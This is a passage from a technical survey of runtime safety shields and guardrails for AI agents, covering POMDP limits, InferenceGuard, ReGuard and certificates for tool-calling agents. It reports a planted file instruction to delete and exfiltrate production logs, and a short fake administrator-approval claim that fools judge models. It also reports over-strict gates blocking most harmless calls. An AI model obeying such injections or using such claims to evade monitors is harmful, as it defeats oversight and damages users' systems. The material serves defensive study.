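The shield can also reduce reward. A rover with noisy position and battery readings had to reach a far corner, and the shield kept sending it back to recharge. In very short episodes, the rover earned more reward without the shield, by risking an empty battery.

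Noisy sensors create a more serious problem. Suppose the drone misreads the marker 1% of the time and both forks are equally likely at first. Three independent readings that all indicate fork A reduce the probability of fork B to about one in a million. But fork B is still possible, so it stays in the tracked set and the drone circles forever.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) reports this effect in tests. On TaxiNet, a benchmark in which an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera, no winning set existed. In another task, the shield left the agent stuck almost all the time. The paper's alternative tracks a range of probabilities for each state. It kept some useful behaviour in both tasks but was too slow for a third task.

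### No algorithm for the general threshold question

A filter that uses probabilities faces a limit under partial observation that does not exist in a finite MDP, where an algorithm can compute the minimal risk. No algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy reaches a target with probability above a given threshold, and *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm* notes that even approximating the best probability is impossible in general. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) derives the result from probabilistic automata, which behave like POMDPs whose observations reveal nothing. Restricting policies to finite memory does not remove the limit.

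So a designer who wants the drone to arrive safely with probability at least 0.99 has no general procedure for finding out whether any policy can do this. The problem is easier when the required probability is one, and *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) gives exponential-time bounds for that case. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020), the source of Carr and colleagues' shield computation, uses the fact that the probability-one case depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely each one is. The method can therefore work with the finitely many sets of states instead of the infinitely many probability distributions over them.

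The threshold question can also be answered for a fixed number of steps, because a computer could in principle check every possible history. For longer runs, Könighofer and colleagues suggest conservative shields that allow only some of the safe actions.

### When a language model only writes text

When a language model only writes text, the filter sees the whole state and knows the transitions exactly. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The difficulty is in defining the failure set, because it requires classifying which texts are harmful, usually with another neural network.

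Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, prove a safety theorem for this setting. The judge assigns a cost $C \ge 0$ to each step, and the discounted total must stay within a budget $d$ in every response, not just on average. They add the remaining budget $z$ to the state:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - C(s_t, y_t)}{\gamma},$$

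where $y_t$ is the next token. With a budget of 10 and $\gamma$ close to 1, steps that cost 4, 3 and 5 take $z$ from 10 to 6, 3 and −2. Once $z$ is zero or below, the task cost becomes infinite.

By the theorem, an optimal policy for this modified task stays within the budget with probability one if its expected cost is finite, because exceeding the budget with any positive probability would make that expected cost infinite. The guarantee therefore assumes that a safe response exists and that the search finds an exact optimum.

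To save computing time, the method's critic reads the language model's internal activations instead of the text. A second theorem covers this step. It assumes that the activations and $z$ determine the costs and transitions just as the text and $z$ do, that the costs are bounded and nonnegative, and that the costs and transitions satisfy continuity conditions. The Bellman equation then holds for the activations, and the resulting policy is the best of those that use the text only through its activations.

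The practical version, InferenceGuard, samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter and repeats. Its critic is trained on responses from the unmodified language model, so it predicts whether that model would end the response within the budget, not whether a safe ending exists. If two rounds of sampling produce no acceptable continuation, the algorithm continues with the ones it has.

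Ji and colleagues tested it on two 7-billion-parameter models. Only one of them, Beaver, had received safety training. They counted a response as safe if its total cost was at most 10.

| Model | Safe responses, without and with InferenceGuard | Average reward | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 29.5% and 91.0% | 6.15 and 6.81 | 1.1 and 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | 75.9% and 100% | 5.83 and 10.27 | 1.2 and 39 |

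On Alpaca, 9% of responses still exceeded the budget, so the practical search did not achieve the theorem's guarantee of staying within it "almost surely". The same cost model guided the search and graded the results, so the 100% for Beaver shows only that the responses were within budget according to that model. A search that picks the highest-reward response from many approved ones also tends to select responses that the cost model wrongly approved. The reported average costs are negative, which conflicts with the assumption that costs are never negative. With negative costs, a response can exceed the budget and come back within it before the response ends. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) to future work.

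### Guardrails that predict consequences

When a model's output steers a car or buys something, harm depends on what happens in the world. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) treats a model acting this way as an agent in a POMDP. Its guardrail, ReGuard, encodes recent observations and actions as an internal state and uses Fisac and colleagues' discounted equation to learn a margin critic on that state. When the critic predicts that failure is unavoidable, a learned backup policy takes over.

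Pandya and colleagues define the safe set by converting each internal state into a single estimate of the world state. They acknowledge that several world states may fit the same internal state, and that a robust version would require all of them to avoid failure. If the estimate is fork A when the agent is at fork B, the guardrail could approve the fatal branch. They prove no safety theorem for the learned guardrail.

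In the main test, language models steered a simulated car past obstacles using a text description of the scene. ReGuard, a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters, failed in 18.8% of runs when it drove the car itself. A controller trained in the same way with direct access to the state failed in 13.2%, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed in 59.4%. The text gave the car's position, its heading and the distances to obstacles, so little of the state was hidden. Even so, ReGuard's critic recognised only 56% of the actions from which its own backup policy could not recover.

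The results in the other two tasks were mixed:

- In a shopping task with a $50 limit, ReGuard stayed within budget from seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o. The model it was built on managed five.
- In a driving-advice task, its warnings cut a simulated driver's failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. If the driver listened only to urgent-sounding advice, the rate fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. The guardrail's prompt included the correct manoeuvre, so this tested persuasion more than judgement.

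Training also needs a simulator that shows which actions end in harm, and many tasks have none.

### Tool calls in a partly hidden world

Many agents act by calling tools that edit files, send messages or move money. This undermines several assumptions that hold for pure text.

| Assumption | Model that only writes text | Agent that calls tools |
|---|---|---|
| The filter sees the whole state | Yes | No, since unread files and other people's actions are hidden |
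| Transitions are known | Yes | Often not, because calls can fail or have unexpected effects |
| Harm labels are correct | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge and on what the tools reveal |
| A safe fallback exists | Usually, by refusing | Not always, since a car still needs steering |

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, prove a guarantee for such agents. They replace the transcript with a short list of yes/no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. The proof makes four assumptions about these facts:

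1. The current facts and the next action determine the probabilities of the next facts, whatever else the transcript contains.
2. Harm is permanent, so the agent cannot enter an unsafe state and leave it unnoticed.
3. The agent can always stop safely and hand over to a human.
4. The environment responds in the same way whichever model makes the call.

The designer must also list every possible outcome of each call, but not the probabilities. The method estimates these from logs and surrounds each estimate with a set $\mathcal{C}_{s,a}$ of plausible distributions. It then computes a worst-case risk, starting from $\bar V_0 = 1$ in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere:

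$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \text{ allowed}}\; \max_{q \in \mathcal{C}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} q(s')\, \bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the logs, every agent behind the shield has at most a $\bar V_T(s_0)$ probability of causing harm within $T$ calls. The calculation assumes that the agent always takes the most dangerous action the shield allows, so the designer can replace the language model without recalculating the bound.

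Ruling out rare harms takes a lot of data. Suppose there are 100 combinations of state and action, each with two possible outcomes, and $\delta = 0.05$. In the calculation, a harmful outcome that never appears in 1,000 logged calls could still have a probability of up to 6.4%. After 100,000 calls, this falls to 0.64%. If the logs contain too few examples of an action, the method assumes the worst outcome on the list.

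Baheri and Wei tested one shield in a simulated file system with seven agents, six of them language models. In 30% of episodes on average, a file contained hidden instructions to delete production logs and email them out. Without the shield, the share of episodes in which an agent caused harm ranged from 0% to 84.7%. With the shield, no agent caused harm in 1,050 episodes, which puts the average rate below 0.29% with 95% confidence. For one model, 31 of 39 attacks succeeded without the shield and none succeeded with it, while the model's task success rate stayed at 55.3%.

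The first assumption can fail because of hidden state. If the facts omit whether a directory is protected, the shield cannot distinguish a protected directory from an unprotected one, as with the two forks. When Baheri and Wei deleted one important fact, statistical tests on the logs detected a problem, but such tests can never prove that the list of facts is complete.

They also prove that if the hidden history can change the outcome probabilities by at most $\eta$ (the sum of the absolute differences), the bound rises by at most $T\eta/2$. For ten calls ($T = 10$), keeping the increase to 0.01 requires $\eta \le 0.002$. They estimated $\eta$ at 0.08 from file-system logs, which is no larger than chance would produce. If $\eta$ were 0.08, it would add 0.4 to a risk budget of 0.05.

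The safe-stop assumption can also fail. *SiLR* (2026), which tests tool calls on a simulated power grid, notes that a plain safe-or-unsafe check can block every step of a recovery when the system is already in violation.

### When a judge supplies the facts

A shield can read a file permission directly, but it needs a judge to decide whether an email contains private data. *MENTOR* (2026) uses a language model to translate the task description and tool outputs into facts for a game-based shield, so a wrong translation can make the shield fail even if the game is correct.

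*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that, if all the facts are correct, a gate that checks each call can enforce exactly those safety rules whose violations its automaton can recognise, without blocking any compliant run. The gate cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it cannot take back a payment. Ray also proves that if rules may use two counters that go down as well as up, no algorithm can always tell whether a rule could ever be broken. Spending caps and "send nothing after access is revoked" can be written in a simpler language, for which an algorithm can always tell.

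If the judge can make mistakes, setting the gate to miss fewer violations causes more false alarms. Ray proves that if the judge misses each harmful call with probability at most $\delta/H$, an episode of $H$ calls is unsafe with probability at most $\delta$. The designer can set the threshold using labelled examples, provided that future harmful calls resemble those examples.

In Ray's tests with $\delta = 0.05$ and single decisions, this procedure made all 23 judges block everything, apparently because each calibration set had only 17 or 18 harmful examples. The standard method needs at least 19 to certify 5%, even for a judge that misses none, and at least 999 for an episode of 50 calls. With $\delta = 0.10$, one of the better judges still blocked 78% of harmless requests.

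An attacker can also break the assumption that future calls resemble the examples. Adding a 16-token claim of administrator approval raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate, but after a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Logs collected without the gate are therefore not enough to determine how well it will work. In 949 episodes with a real agent, a strict gate cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it stopped 78% of calls and lowered task success from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it.
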